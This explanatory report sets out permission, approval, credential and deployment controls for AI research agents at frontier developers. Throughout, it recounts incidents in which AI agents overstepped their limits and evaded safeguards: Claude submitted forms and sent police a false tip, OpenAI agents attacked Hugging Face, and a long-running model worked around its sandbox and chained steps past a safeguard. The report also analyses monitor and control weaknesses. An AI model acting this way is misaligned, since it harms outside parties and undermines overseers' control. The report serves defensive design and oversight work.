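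Anthropic disclosed a milder but more varied set of cases on October 9. The company had let its models use the live web for research tasks and relied on instructions and tool limits to keep them to those tasks. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that models ran commands on a university's server, submitted a real government form, obtained data that normally costs money, and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody acted on it.

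Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company dropped some evaluations, moved others offline, and built blocking tools that stopped every reported case in tests. That result is encouraging but limited, because engineers could have designed the tools around cases they already knew. The shut-off would also have missed one of the cases, which occurred while a researcher was using Claude for ordinary internal work rather than an evaluation. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic plans to move its internal agents onto central, isolated infrastructure with closer monitoring.

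### Drawing up the permissions

The first step is to list every tool and system that an agent can reach, directly or indirectly. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access in July, but they could reach a service that did. Engineers should therefore record what each listed service can contact, add those systems to the list, and repeat until they find nothing new.

They then sort the actions by how much harm each could do and how hard it would be to undo. DeBardeleben (2026) argues for scaling trust this way in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where agents might run physics simulations, and contrasts an assistant that only summarises logs with one that can change a simulation's inputs and submit the job. The limits should also depend on how likely people are to notice a failure. A simple version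 for a research agent might look like this.

| Possible harm | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Edit a draft file: allow and log | Send a search query to an outside site: allow for listed sites |
| Large | Change shared training code: require a separate reviewer | Publish internal files or delete the only copy of a checkpoint: require two people |

The rules for an AI agent should list the few actions its task needs and block all others, because nobody can list every bad action in advance. In Anthropic's police case, for example, Search Engine Journal reports that Claude's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms.

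An agent's access should therefore be limited to what its current task needs and end when the task does. For example, the fictional developer's agent that is trying to speed up the training code needs to read that code, write to its own copy, and start small timing jobs. It doesn't need customer data, other teams' checkpoints or the internet. If its next task is to summarise recent papers, it should get access to the papers and lose access to the training code. In practice this requires credentials that expire, so that old permissions don't accumulate.

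The enforcement point has to be outside the model, because instructions and training reduce misbehaviour without ruling it out. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack infrastructure outside its task, and found that the instructions and software from its public products could reduce this more than a hundredfold. But suppose the fictional developer's 20,000 agents each take 50 actions an hour, or a million in total, and one action in 100,000 is an attempt at something forbidden. The agents would make ten such attempts an hour, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave more than two a day. In the September run, the agent misbehaved even though OpenAI's reward signal had already correctly penalised the behaviour.

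DeBardeleben recommends that the process proposing a grave action should not be its only approver and auditor. A scientist who loosens a check to make a failed run look successful knows they risk losing their job or reputation. An agent has no career to lose, so the review has to happen before the action. DeBardeleben partly agrees with the objection that the law can hold the company responsible, as it does for autopilots and medical devices, but argues that unless liability leads to preventive controls, it will mostly matter after the harm.

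The second approver also has to differ meaningfully from the first. Two agents running on the same weights are likely to make the same mistakes. Agents can also share information, as OpenAI's did through the software service in July. A different model that cannot communicate with the first would be better, and a person would be better still for the few actions that justify the time.

### Merging code, starting a job and reaching the internet

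An agent should be able to edit its own copy of the code and propose changes, but a different person or system should merge them. The automated tests should run where the agent can't edit them. A reviewing model can handle most proposals, but a person should approve changes to a short list of protected code, including the core training program, the graders that score models, the monitors and the access system.

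Engineers can undo a merge in minutes, but once a large training run has used the merged code, restoring the old version doesn't remove the effects from the new model's weights. The check therefore has to happen before the next large run. A developer could merge freely but have people read every protected change before any run above a set size.

An agent that starts a training job needs permissions as well as a quota of chips. These set which data the job may read, where it may write and whether it has any network access. In DeBardeleben's main example, an agent is asked to rescue a failed physics simulation and can change its settings and resubmit it. The quickest way to make the job finish may be to loosen a tolerance or remove the diagnostic that keeps failing, which would hide the problem that scientists need to see. An agent asked to keep a training run going might likewise disable a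 safety check that keeps stopping it, so permission to restart a job shouldn't include permission to edit its checks.

Agents should have no internet access by default. Many search tasks can use a stored copy of the web. If an agent needs live pages, it can request them through a gateway that allows only listed sites. Reading and sending should be separate permissions, because many tasks require only reading. The agent that posted Securities and Exchange Commission information elsewhere, for instance, had been searching federal websites. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of an online form, but the model submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. A gateway that blocked form submissions could have prevented this.

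The separation isn't perfect. Even a request to read a page sends some information to the site, and a badly built site may let a visitor change things by requesting a page. Limiting agents to listed sites reduces the problem because someone can check those sites first. A general permission to use the internet is too broad to be useful. In August, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and the model took unauthorised actions without leaving its sandbox.

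### How many approvals people can handle

Suppose the fictional developer sends 0.1% of its agents' million hourly actions to people, and each takes three minutes to decide. Then it needs

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 3 / 60 = 50 reviewers

on duty at all times. If it sends 1%, it needs 500. Agents don't sleep, and filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, so these figures mean staffs of 250 and 2,500. The larger is two and a half times the number of researchers at the company. Even 50 on duty is a little too few, since requests arrive unevenly and a team with no slack can't catch up after a busy spell.

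At 0.1%, each agent asks a person for approval about once every 20 hours. Approval can therefore apply only to things an agent does less than once a day, not to whole categories such as "using the internet" or "editing code". The next table shows the load from a few possible rules. The developer still runs 10,000 jobs a day, and the other volumes and the review times are invented.

| What needs a person's approval | Requests per hour | Minutes each | Reviewers on duty |
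|---|---|---|---|
| Every web request, at five per agent per hour | 100,000 | 3 | 5,000 |
| Every merge, at one per agent per day | 833 | 30 | 417 |
| Every job on the cluster | 417 | 3 | 21 |
| Merges to protected code, at 2% of merges | 17 | 30 | 8 |
| Adding a site to the approved list | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Training jobs above 10^24 FLOP | Fewer than 1 | 120 | Fewer than 1 |

The last three rules together need about ten or eleven reviewers on duty, which a large company can easily afford. Large training jobs are the easiest to control because the whole fleet delivers only 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. That is enough to complete at most about three such jobs, so reviewers can spend two hours on each. Actions that use little compute, such as web requests, are harder to control. Reviewers can't approve each request individually, but they can approve a site once and let the gateway apply that decision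 to every later request.

A model can also review the requests first. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs it tested. If such a model could safely clear 95% of the fictional developer's 10,000 requests an hour, the developer would need 25 people to review the rest, rather than 500 to review them all. But it would rely on the model for 9,500 decisions an hour, so it would need to know how often the model wrongly approves a request.

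Human reviewers are likely to get into the habit of approving requests when dangerous ones are rare. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each request makes 160 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, that reviewer sees a dangerous one about every 62 shifts, or roughly once every three months. The developer could plant fake dangerous requests, perhaps one in 100, to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch.

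Reviewers can also examine a sample of actions after they happen. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the July attack, spread over several days. The fictional developer's agents take that many in just over a minute, so nobody could read every action as it happens. But if reviewers had read a random 0.1% of actions, they would have seen about 18 of the 17,600. That is enough to discover and stop a long campaign, provided that the reviewers recognise what they see and have the authority to act. OpenAI's staff investigated odd behaviour on June 27 and let the test continue. Sampling does not help against a single action that does all its harm at once, so the time available for approving actions in advance is best spent on those.

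### Protecting the access system

All of these rules depend on software that checks requests and on files that list who may do what. At a company where AI writes most of the code, agents may write this software too. An agent with permission to edit the access rules can give itself every other permission. It may do so without scheming, for example by changing a rule because its job keeps failing with an "access denied" error.

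In its lessons from the July attack, OpenAI advises companies to assume that models may attack the control environment. It also warns that a secure system can become insecure by accident when several unrelated changes over days or weeks combine to open a gap. With agents merging thousands of changes a day, such combinations will be common, and reviewing each change alone won't find them all.

The access system should therefore be small and separate. Its code, rules and logs should sit on machines that research agents can't write to, and separate machines should build and install it. Keeping the system small also lets people read every change to it. If engineers make 40 changes a week and two people each spend an hour reading every change, the work takes 80 hours, or two full-time employees. At one merge per agent per day, the developer's agents make 140,000 merges a week to everything else,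 which is too many for any human team to read with the same care.

A sensible arrangement would give the power to change the rules to a named security team that doesn't report to the people running the research. Two members would have to approve any change that gives agents more access, and the change would expire unless they renewed it. One person could tighten a rule or stop an agent at any hour, since doing so by mistake would only delay work. Agents could suggest changes but never approve or install them. Research managers could ask for exceptions but not grant them to their own projects, because they are under the most pressure to finish a run.

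The two-person rule also guards against a dishonest employee, whom Delaney and colleagues treat as a separate threat from a misbehaving model. They recommend that developers report their models' internal uses and permissions, and tell regulators in confidence how many employees have each level of access.

Agents can still help protect the system by attacking it to find weaknesses. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test whether its security controls work. A simpler version would send the access system a fixed set of forbidden requests every hour and alert the security team if any succeeded. This tests the whole system at once, so it can catch a gap created by several changes together. The testing agents would need tight limits of their own and shouldn't be able to edit the list of requests or the results.

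### What narrow access costs

Software checks delay an agent very little. If each one takes a tenth of a second, an agent taking 50 actions an hour loses five seconds every hour. Waiting for human approval causes much longer delays. Suppose each decision takes half an hour, including time in the queue, and the agent can't do anything else meanwhile. If 1% of actions need approval, the agent works for two hours and then waits for half an hour, so it loses 20% of its time. At 0.1%, it loses 2.4%. An agent that can switch to another task loses less.

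Some drawbacks of these limits are harder to measure. Researchers don't always know in advance what they will need, so the approved list may leave out a useful source. An agent might work all night and then fail because it couldn't open one file. Anthropic may also learn less about how its models behave on the live web if it tests them offline.

Narrow access can provoke the behaviour it is meant to contain. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. They were also more likely to probe the longer they worked. In OpenAI's July test, the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another through the software service. These findings support checking that each task is possible with the access provided, and letting an agent report that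 it is stuck without losing reward. Giving agents wide access instead would mean that an agent could do more damage when it got stuck on something else.

The best argument for narrow access is that it limits the damage agents can do before anyone detects a problem, and does so better than any later response could. OpenAI's agents reached the internet 11 days before the company detected suspicious activity. In 11 days the fictional developer's agents would take 264 million actions. Narrow access may also save more agent time than it loses. A loss of 2.4% of agent time comes to about nine days a year, while OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning in August lasted two weeks. Tighter permissions would therefore save time overall if they prevented one full stop of that length each year. The comparison is rough, because the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's work and tighter permissions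 would not prevent every incident.

It also leaves out the effects on people outside the developer. Hugging Face, the owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package, and the Philadelphia police all had to deal with agents they had never agreed to host. A developer that weighs only its own research time against its own pauses will give its agents more access than it should.

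## Issuing and revoking credentials for AI agents

A gateway can apply the right permissions only if it can identify the agent making a request. The agent proves its identity with a credential, and anyone who copies it may be able to do everything the agent can. Exposed credentials helped OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in July. A developer therefore has to decide who issues each credential, how much authority an agent may pass on, when the credential expires and how to cancel it early.

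### Shared accounts and long-lived keys

Suppose 500 of the fictional developer's agents share one account for the training code, and one of them starts deleting tests. The log shows the same account name for every action, so engineers can't tell which agent is responsible. Shutting off the account would also stop the other 499 agents, so an engineer with a deadline will want to be sure before doing it.

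When an agent uses an engineer's login, the log records the agent's actions as the engineer's. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and access rights, tied to the person or system that operates it.

The post also warns against long-lived keys. Many services accept such a key from anyone who presents it, and people often leave keys in configuration files and logs, where an agent looking for a way past an obstacle can find them. A better design ties the agent's token to a private key. Each request must carry a signature that only the private key can produce, so a copied token is useless on its own.

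A developer can also keep reusable credentials away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a custodian holds the credentials, checks that the user approved the operation, and carries it out. The agent can't leak the credentials because it never has them, but it could still persuade a person to approve a harmful operation.

### From a person to an agent to its sub-agents

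*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme built on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The scheme could also run inside a single organisation. For the agent with the speed problem, it would work like this.

1. The engineer logs in and receives a token that identifies the engineer.
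2. The engineer registers the agent, which receives a token that identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
3. The engineer signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two, states what the agent may do and expires after 12 hours.

A service that receives a request can check the signatures and expiry time and trace the agent's authority back to a named person.

The agent may then split up its job. One sub-agent looks for slow parts of the code and needs only to read it. Another runs timing tests and needs 16 chips. Each sub-agent's authority should fit inside its parent's and end no later:

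scope(child) ⊆ scope(parent), and expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent).

Cryptography can enforce this. With tokens called macaroons, which appear in one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, the issuer computes a first signature from a secret key and the token's identifier. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction by computing

new signature = H(old signature, restriction),

where H is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The parent hands over the list of restrictions and only the newest signature. The sub-agent can add further restrictions, but it can't remove one, because it would need the older signature. The issuer knows the secret key, so it can recompute the whole chain and check it.

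The mathematics guarantees only that authority shrinks, so someone still has to choose the right scope, and the credential has to express it. Suppose the engineer lets the agent change its own copy of the code, but the token's scope is written as "may write code". The code server would accept the token and let the agent change the shared copy too. Zhou and Zhang describe the same failure when a permission to email one person becomes a general permission to send mail.

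Narrower scopes don't limit the sub-agents' total use either. An agent with an allowance of 768 chip-hours could give two sub-agents 768 each, and together they could use 1,536 without either exceeding its limit. A central record can prevent this by reserving part of the shared allowance before a sub-agent uses it. Each reservation has to happen in one indivisible step so that two sub-agents can't both claim the last chip-hour. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes this kind of reservation, followed by a single-use credential.

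### How long a token should last

If nobody notices a fault, the agent can keep using its credential until the credential expires. At 50 actions an hour, the fictional developer's agents could do the following in that time.

| Credential lasts | Actions by one agent | Actions by all 20,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 108,000 | 2.16 billion |
| 1 day | 1,200 | 24 million |
| 1 hour | 50 | 1 million |
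| 35 seconds, the time Control Room takes to stop a model | Fewer than 1 | About 9,700 |

A one-hour token does little to restrain a faulty agent if the issuer renews it for any agent that asks, because the agent can keep renewing it. The short life would still hinder a thief who copied the token and couldn't renew it. Each renewal has to depend on a fresh check that the task is still open, that the engineer who answers for the agent still works on the project, and that the monitors haven't flagged anything.

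With 20,000 agents renewing every hour, the issuer makes 480,000 decisions a day, or between five and six a second. If people spent one minute on each, the work would take 8,000 hours a day and occupy 1,000 full-time staff, as many as the company has researchers. So software must do the checking, and people can deal with the exceptions. If the software wrongly refuses one renewal in 10,000, it stops 48 agents a day, few enough for two or three employees to investigate them all.

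Even a weak check helps if it runs often. Suppose it has a 10% chance of catching a given fault each hour. The chance that the fault survives a whole day is then

0.9^24 ≈ 8%.

This calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching a fault. A check that doesn't cover the relevant evidence will miss the fault every hour for 90 days.

Frequent renewal also makes the issuer a single point of failure. If it is down for more than an hour, every agent stops. As with Control Room, stopping is probably the right way to fail, but the developer will want a backup issuer. The developer should also stagger renewals so that 20,000 requests don't arrive at once.

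An hour is still too long for the most serious actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written with cyber agencies from four other countries, warns that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. In the guide's example, an attacker compromises one component of a customer-support agent that relies on cached approvals, and gains access to account records and then refunds. The guide recommends requiring fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Checking every action would require the fictional developer to make about 280 decisions a second, so it would need software like the kind Anthropic already uses to check each agent action.

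### What revocation can and can't undo

When someone spots a fault, waiting for the token to expire is too slow. The issuer has to refuse renewal and tell the scheduler, the code server and the gateway to immediately reject the token. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting the token until it expires.

The issuer also has to find the agent's sub-agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests linking the ID of each AI instance (roughly one chat session or one running agent) to the IDs of any instances that created it, so that an investigator can start from one instance and trace all the related ones.

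Some sub-agents serve several parents. Suppose two projects use the same code-reading agent, and the developer shuts down one project. Zhou and Zhang describe a method that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of authority remains. This suits a project that ends normally. But if the shared agent is itself the problem, the second chain would preserve its access, so the developer also needs a way to revoke that access directly.

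Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't cancel requests it has already sent. If the agent started a 12-hour training job an hour ago, the job will run for another 11 hours unless the scheduler cancels it. Revocation also can't retrieve files that have left the company. Sometimes the connection fails before the service replies, so nobody knows whether a request succeeded. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording such requests and counting them against the shared limit until the service confirms what happened. Otherwise, a retry might start the same job twice.

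The records have to outlast the agents, because a bad change to the training code may be discovered months after the agent that made it is gone. If each action takes a kilobyte to log, the fictional developer's agents produce 24 gigabytes of logs a day, or just under nine terabytes a year, about the size of four or five copies of a trillion-weight model. Recording the agents' full reasoning would take far more space, and according to the six-agency guide, long reasoning chains make logs large, repetitive and hard to search.

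### What official guidance asks for

The guide comes from six agencies, two in the United States and one each in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates. An organisation should keep a registry that ties each identity to an authorised role, regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Credentials should expire when the agent's job ends. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and any delegation should have a time limit and a record of each grant in the chain.

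This advice fits a development loop well, but the guide also recommends that organisations use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Editing the code that trains a frontier model meets neither condition, so a developer that used agents for this would be going against the guide even if it followed every recommendation on credentials. Following the guide is also voluntary.

NIST's cybersecurity centre has made less progress. In February 2026, it asked the public how organisations should identify agents and issue, update and revoke keys, and how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). It listed standards that might help, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running software a cryptographic identity. One possible use case was agents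 that develop and deploy software, which is close to what happens in the loop. The first phase would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help a company whose servers had been reached by somebody else's agents.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's web page on the work, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for super intelligence), summarizes the comments but still describes the project as potential. The plan is to produce a practice guide with a working example built from commercial products. Until that guide exists, the project has no detailed standard for agents' credentials that legislators can refer to.

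### When the weights change

Every two weeks, the fictional developer switches its 20,000 agents to a new checkpoint. Should an agent's credentials still work after the switch, when its name, tasks and notes are the same but a different model makes its decisions?

Researchers define an agent instance in different ways. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues define it by its user and its history of interaction, so an agent that keeps its history through the switch might count as the same one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a running copy of a particular model with its tools and memory, which suggests that new weights make a new agent. Booth and colleagues leave open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. In practice, the answer depends on what each kind of credential costs and how it fails.

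| Credential tied to | When the weights change | Cost | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role, such as "code optimiser" | It carries over | Almost none | An unassessed model inherits all the access at once |
| Task | It carries over until the task ends | A new credential for each task | The new model gets the next credential without question |
| Fingerprint of the weights | It stops working | An approval for each checkpoint | Harmless changes halt work, so people start approving everything |

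A fingerprint is a short number that software computes from a model's whole weights file. Changing one weight in a trillion gives a completely different fingerprint, so a new fingerprint shows that the file changed but not by how much. Engineers often store a model's weights less precisely to save memory, which changes the fingerprint but barely affects the model's behaviour. Giving the agent a dangerous new tool doesn't change the fingerprint, because the tool isn't part of the weights file.

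The best arrangement probably combines short-lived tokens with a list of approved pairs of roles and checkpoints. The agent gets a one-hour token for one task. At each renewal, the issuer checks that the agent's role and the fingerprint of its weights are on the list as a pair. If the developer has ten roles and 13 checkpoints in 26 weeks, people have to consider 130 pairs, or five a week, which is few enough to spend a day or two on each. For low-risk roles, the developer might approve a checkpoint automatically if it falls within a range that an assessor has agreed in advance. A person should always approve checkpoints for roles that can change protected code.

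A new checkpoint would then start with summaries and small experiments and gain access to more sensitive work later, in line with the six-agency guide's recommendation to deploy in phases. The main drawback is that the developer has to keep the old checkpoint running for the roles the new one can't yet fill. That takes extra servers and makes faults harder to reproduce.

The issuer also needs to know which weights an agent is using, and it can't rely on the agent to report this. The guide calls for agents to prove that they are running unmodified code, but a new checkpoint can change an agent's behaviour without changing its code. The server that loads the weights should therefore compute the weights' fingerprint and sign it. At ten gigabytes a second, reading a two-terabyte model takes a little over three minutes, and the server has to do this only when it loads the model.

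### Two approvers for access to the weights

An agent can use a model without being able to copy it, by sending requests to a server that holds the weights and returns only the answers. Few jobs require access to the weights themselves, apart from moving a model to another cluster, training it further or backing it up. Requiring two people to approve each of these jobs would delay very little research.

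The six-agency guide recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Copying a frontier model's weights is surely a high-stakes action. Having two people approve it would be safer than having one person and several agents do so, because the agents may share the same faults.

How much a second approver helps depends on how many people can approve. Suppose that in any year each approver has a 1% chance of being bribed or having their account stolen. With n approvers, the chance that a thief gets at least one is 1 − 0.99^n, and the chance of at least two is

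1 − 0.99^n − n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1).

| People who can approve | One approval needed | Two approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Cutting the list of approvers from 50 to five reduces risk more than adding a second approval, and doing both reduces it far more than either alone. The figures assume that the approvers fail independently. If all five report to the same manager or use the same compromised login system, the real risk is much higher.

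The developer can enforce the rule by encrypting the weights and splitting the key among the approvers, a technique called secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 42. Software picks a random slope, say 15, and draws the line f(x) = 42 + 15x. It gives the first approver f(1) = 57, the second f(2) = 72, and so on. Any two approvers can work out the line and find its value at x = 0, which is the key. One approver alone can't, because lines through a single point can have any value at x = 0. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so that a single share gives its holder no information about the key.

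Once a server loads the weights, however, they usually sit in its memory without that encryption, so someone who controls the server might copy them without asking either approver. Slow outgoing connections help because, at ten megabytes a second, two terabytes would take more than two days to transfer, which gives the monitors time to notice. The approvers' software should also send the key straight to a named machine, so that no person holds the whole key.

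### Privacy and the power of the issuer

Credentials that make agents traceable also make their users traceable. South and colleagues warn that a company providing logins for agents could follow each agent across many services and build a profile of its user. One remedy is to give the agent a different identifier at each service. Another is to let the agent prove a single fact, such as that its operator has a licence, without revealing the rest of the credential. Both complicate the system, and the second needs extra work to support revocation on a large scale.

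An ID can link an agent to a person without making the person's name public. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for example in a lawsuit. When Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip, an ID naming Anthropic would have shown the police whom to call without identifying the researcher. An agent that breaks in with stolen credentials won't present its own ID, so the developer's gateway would have to attach one to all outgoing traffic, and other organisations would have to recognise it. The 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments with IDs for now, and says services should still admit AI systems that lack them.

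A company's full record of what an engineer's agents do is also a record of the engineer's work. Managers could use it to rank staff, or to find out who had used an agent to collect evidence for a complaint to a regulator. To limit this, the security team could read the logs by agent number, look up the engineer only during an investigation, and record every lookup.

The issuer has even more power than the people who read the logs. Whoever controls its signing key can create an agent that every gateway trusts, or stop all 20,000 agents within an hour by refusing to renew their credentials. The key should have the same two-of-five protection as the weights. A second team should also compare the credentials issued with the agents running, as the guide recommends, because an agent that appears on only one list may be a forgery.

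A government could go further and have an outside body issue credentials for research agents. The government could then stop automated research by having those credentials revoked, but anyone who hacked or bribed the body could do the same, and an official could halt a company's research before a court had heard the case. In a milder version, the developer would issue the credentials and give the outside body a live list of them. The body could see which checkpoints were working in which roles, but would need a separate legal power to stop them.

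## Limiting how a developer uses its own new models

The issuer of credentials can refuse a token to any checkpoint that is not approved for a role, but someone has to decide when to approve it. A developer can use a gate, which allows a model to do more kinds of work as evidence about it comes in, or a waiting period, which keeps the model out of some work for a fixed number of days regardless of the evidence.

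### Widening use in stages

Suppose the fictional developer first tests each checkpoint on isolated machines. If the results are good, 200 agents (1% of the total) switch to it for a week and do work that is easy to undo, such as summarising papers. In the second week, 4,000 agents use it and may run small experiments. The checkpoint can take roles that change the training code only after that second week. Staff can send it back a stage at any time.

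The stages matter because a model usually gets more access once it is deployed internally. Under the policy OpenAI published in November 2026, models under research stay in sandboxes, but staff can connect an internally deployed model to Slack, code repositories and more of the internet.

The first tests aren't enough on their own, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means thinking about what a test is meant to measure. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Test scores are therefore more useful for comparing two models than for predicting how often either will misbehave. The first stage of a gate should check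 whether the new checkpoint does any worse than the one it would replace.

The later stages produce evidence from real work, though less than one might expect. At 50 actions an hour, 200 agents take 1.68 million actions in a week. If none of these is a serious breach, the 95% upper limit on the rate of breaches is about

3 / 1,680,000, or 1 in 560,000.

All 20,000 agents together take 24 million actions a day, so at that upper limit they would commit about 43 serious breaches a day. If 4,000 agents then run for a second week without a serious breach, the upper limit falls to about two a day.

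Even this assumes that the monitors catch every breach, that breaches occur independently, and that the later work resembles the earlier work. An agent needs a separate trial for each sensitive role. One that summarises papers has few chances to tamper with a grader, so a clean record at that job is little evidence of how it would treat the training code.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods. In May, the company announced that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring.

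Earlier models generally stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post results only to Slack, while the public benchmark's instructions were to post them to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox and then posted the results there. In another case, it got around a safeguard through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed these failures.

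OpenAI paused access and made four changes before restoring it:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks.
- It built a monitor that examines the whole course of a task and can pause it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

Engineers then reran a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

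This is a fairly good example of a gate because the company began with a few users, found faults and reduced access, at some disadvantage to itself. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi quotes roon, an OpenAI employee, who took it as a good sign for safety that the company had withdrawn a "well loved system" even though this reduced internal acceleration.

thezvi objects that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". A model may pass the rerun because engineers have fixed the faults they know about, while others remain. OpenAI partly concedes this, since it says no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and its answer is to keep monitoring. But engineers can also tune a monitor too closely to past incidents. One remedy would be to build the monitor using half the incidents and test it on the other half.

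OpenAI published no rates for the rerun, and it acknowledges that the model might not attempt the same thing twice. The new monitor also lets the user decide whether to continue, and the user is often the person waiting for the result. At the fictional developer, someone outside the project would decide.

The pause also couldn't undo what OpenAI's unreleased model had already contributed to AI research outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub posting, but other people had already copied the method into record-setting entries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also adopted the method and credited the source.

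OpenAI published its account on July 20, the day it began containing the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were running in tests with some safeguards off, so the attack doesn't contradict what the company said about staff use. But it does mean a gate has to cover testing as well as ordinary work.

### Withdrawing a model

OpenAI's Control Room can stop a model in seconds, but someone must first decide to stop it. In the September incident, monitoring detected the breach after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to end the run, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI also found that reviewers had misread some earlier alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, they took this to mean that it hadn't reached an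 outside service, although it had.

A developer can avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance what will trigger a withdrawal. For example, it could automatically remove a checkpoint from every role with network access after a confirmed bypass of a network limit, and require someone to justify restoring it. The developer should also keep the previous checkpoint ready to take over. Otherwise a withdrawal stops the research, and managers will want more certainty before they order one.

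Evidence of a fault may emerge only after a developer has replaced the faulty checkpoint. On June 18 an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. Mediafax reports that OpenAI identified the incident on August 11, 54 days later. In that time the fictional developer would have replaced its checkpoint three times. Withdrawing the old checkpoint would achieve nothing by then, so the developer would have to test the later checkpoints for the same fault and review the code that the faulty one had changed.

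### Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that AI companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His November essay proposed doing this with a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which collects hostile reactions to the essay, he compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep automated research from running out of control and give people time to study the new model.

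The essay contains two versions, and *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes both.

| | Anthropic's own rule | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Which models | Each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" |
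| What the developer may not do | Apply the model to research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models | Use it to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models |
| Who can lengthen it | Anthropic | A qualified government agency |

Anthropic calls its rule an experiment. The rule exempts work on safety, security and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend). Amodei draws the line at capability research because he sees AI's role in AI research as a spectrum. It runs from routine jobs that AI has done for years, such as writing code to filter data, to full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks AI can't yet do but may be able to in the near future.

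A waiting period is much easier to apply than a gate, because counting days is easier than judging evidence, but it ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything. If a full assessment takes four weeks, as at the fictional developer, a 14-day wait ends two weeks before the results arrive, while a 60-day wait leaves about a month to act on them. The two kinds of rule work better together, with the wait as a minimum and the gate determining what happens afterwards.

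Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which is closer to a gate on internal use than either of its other measures.

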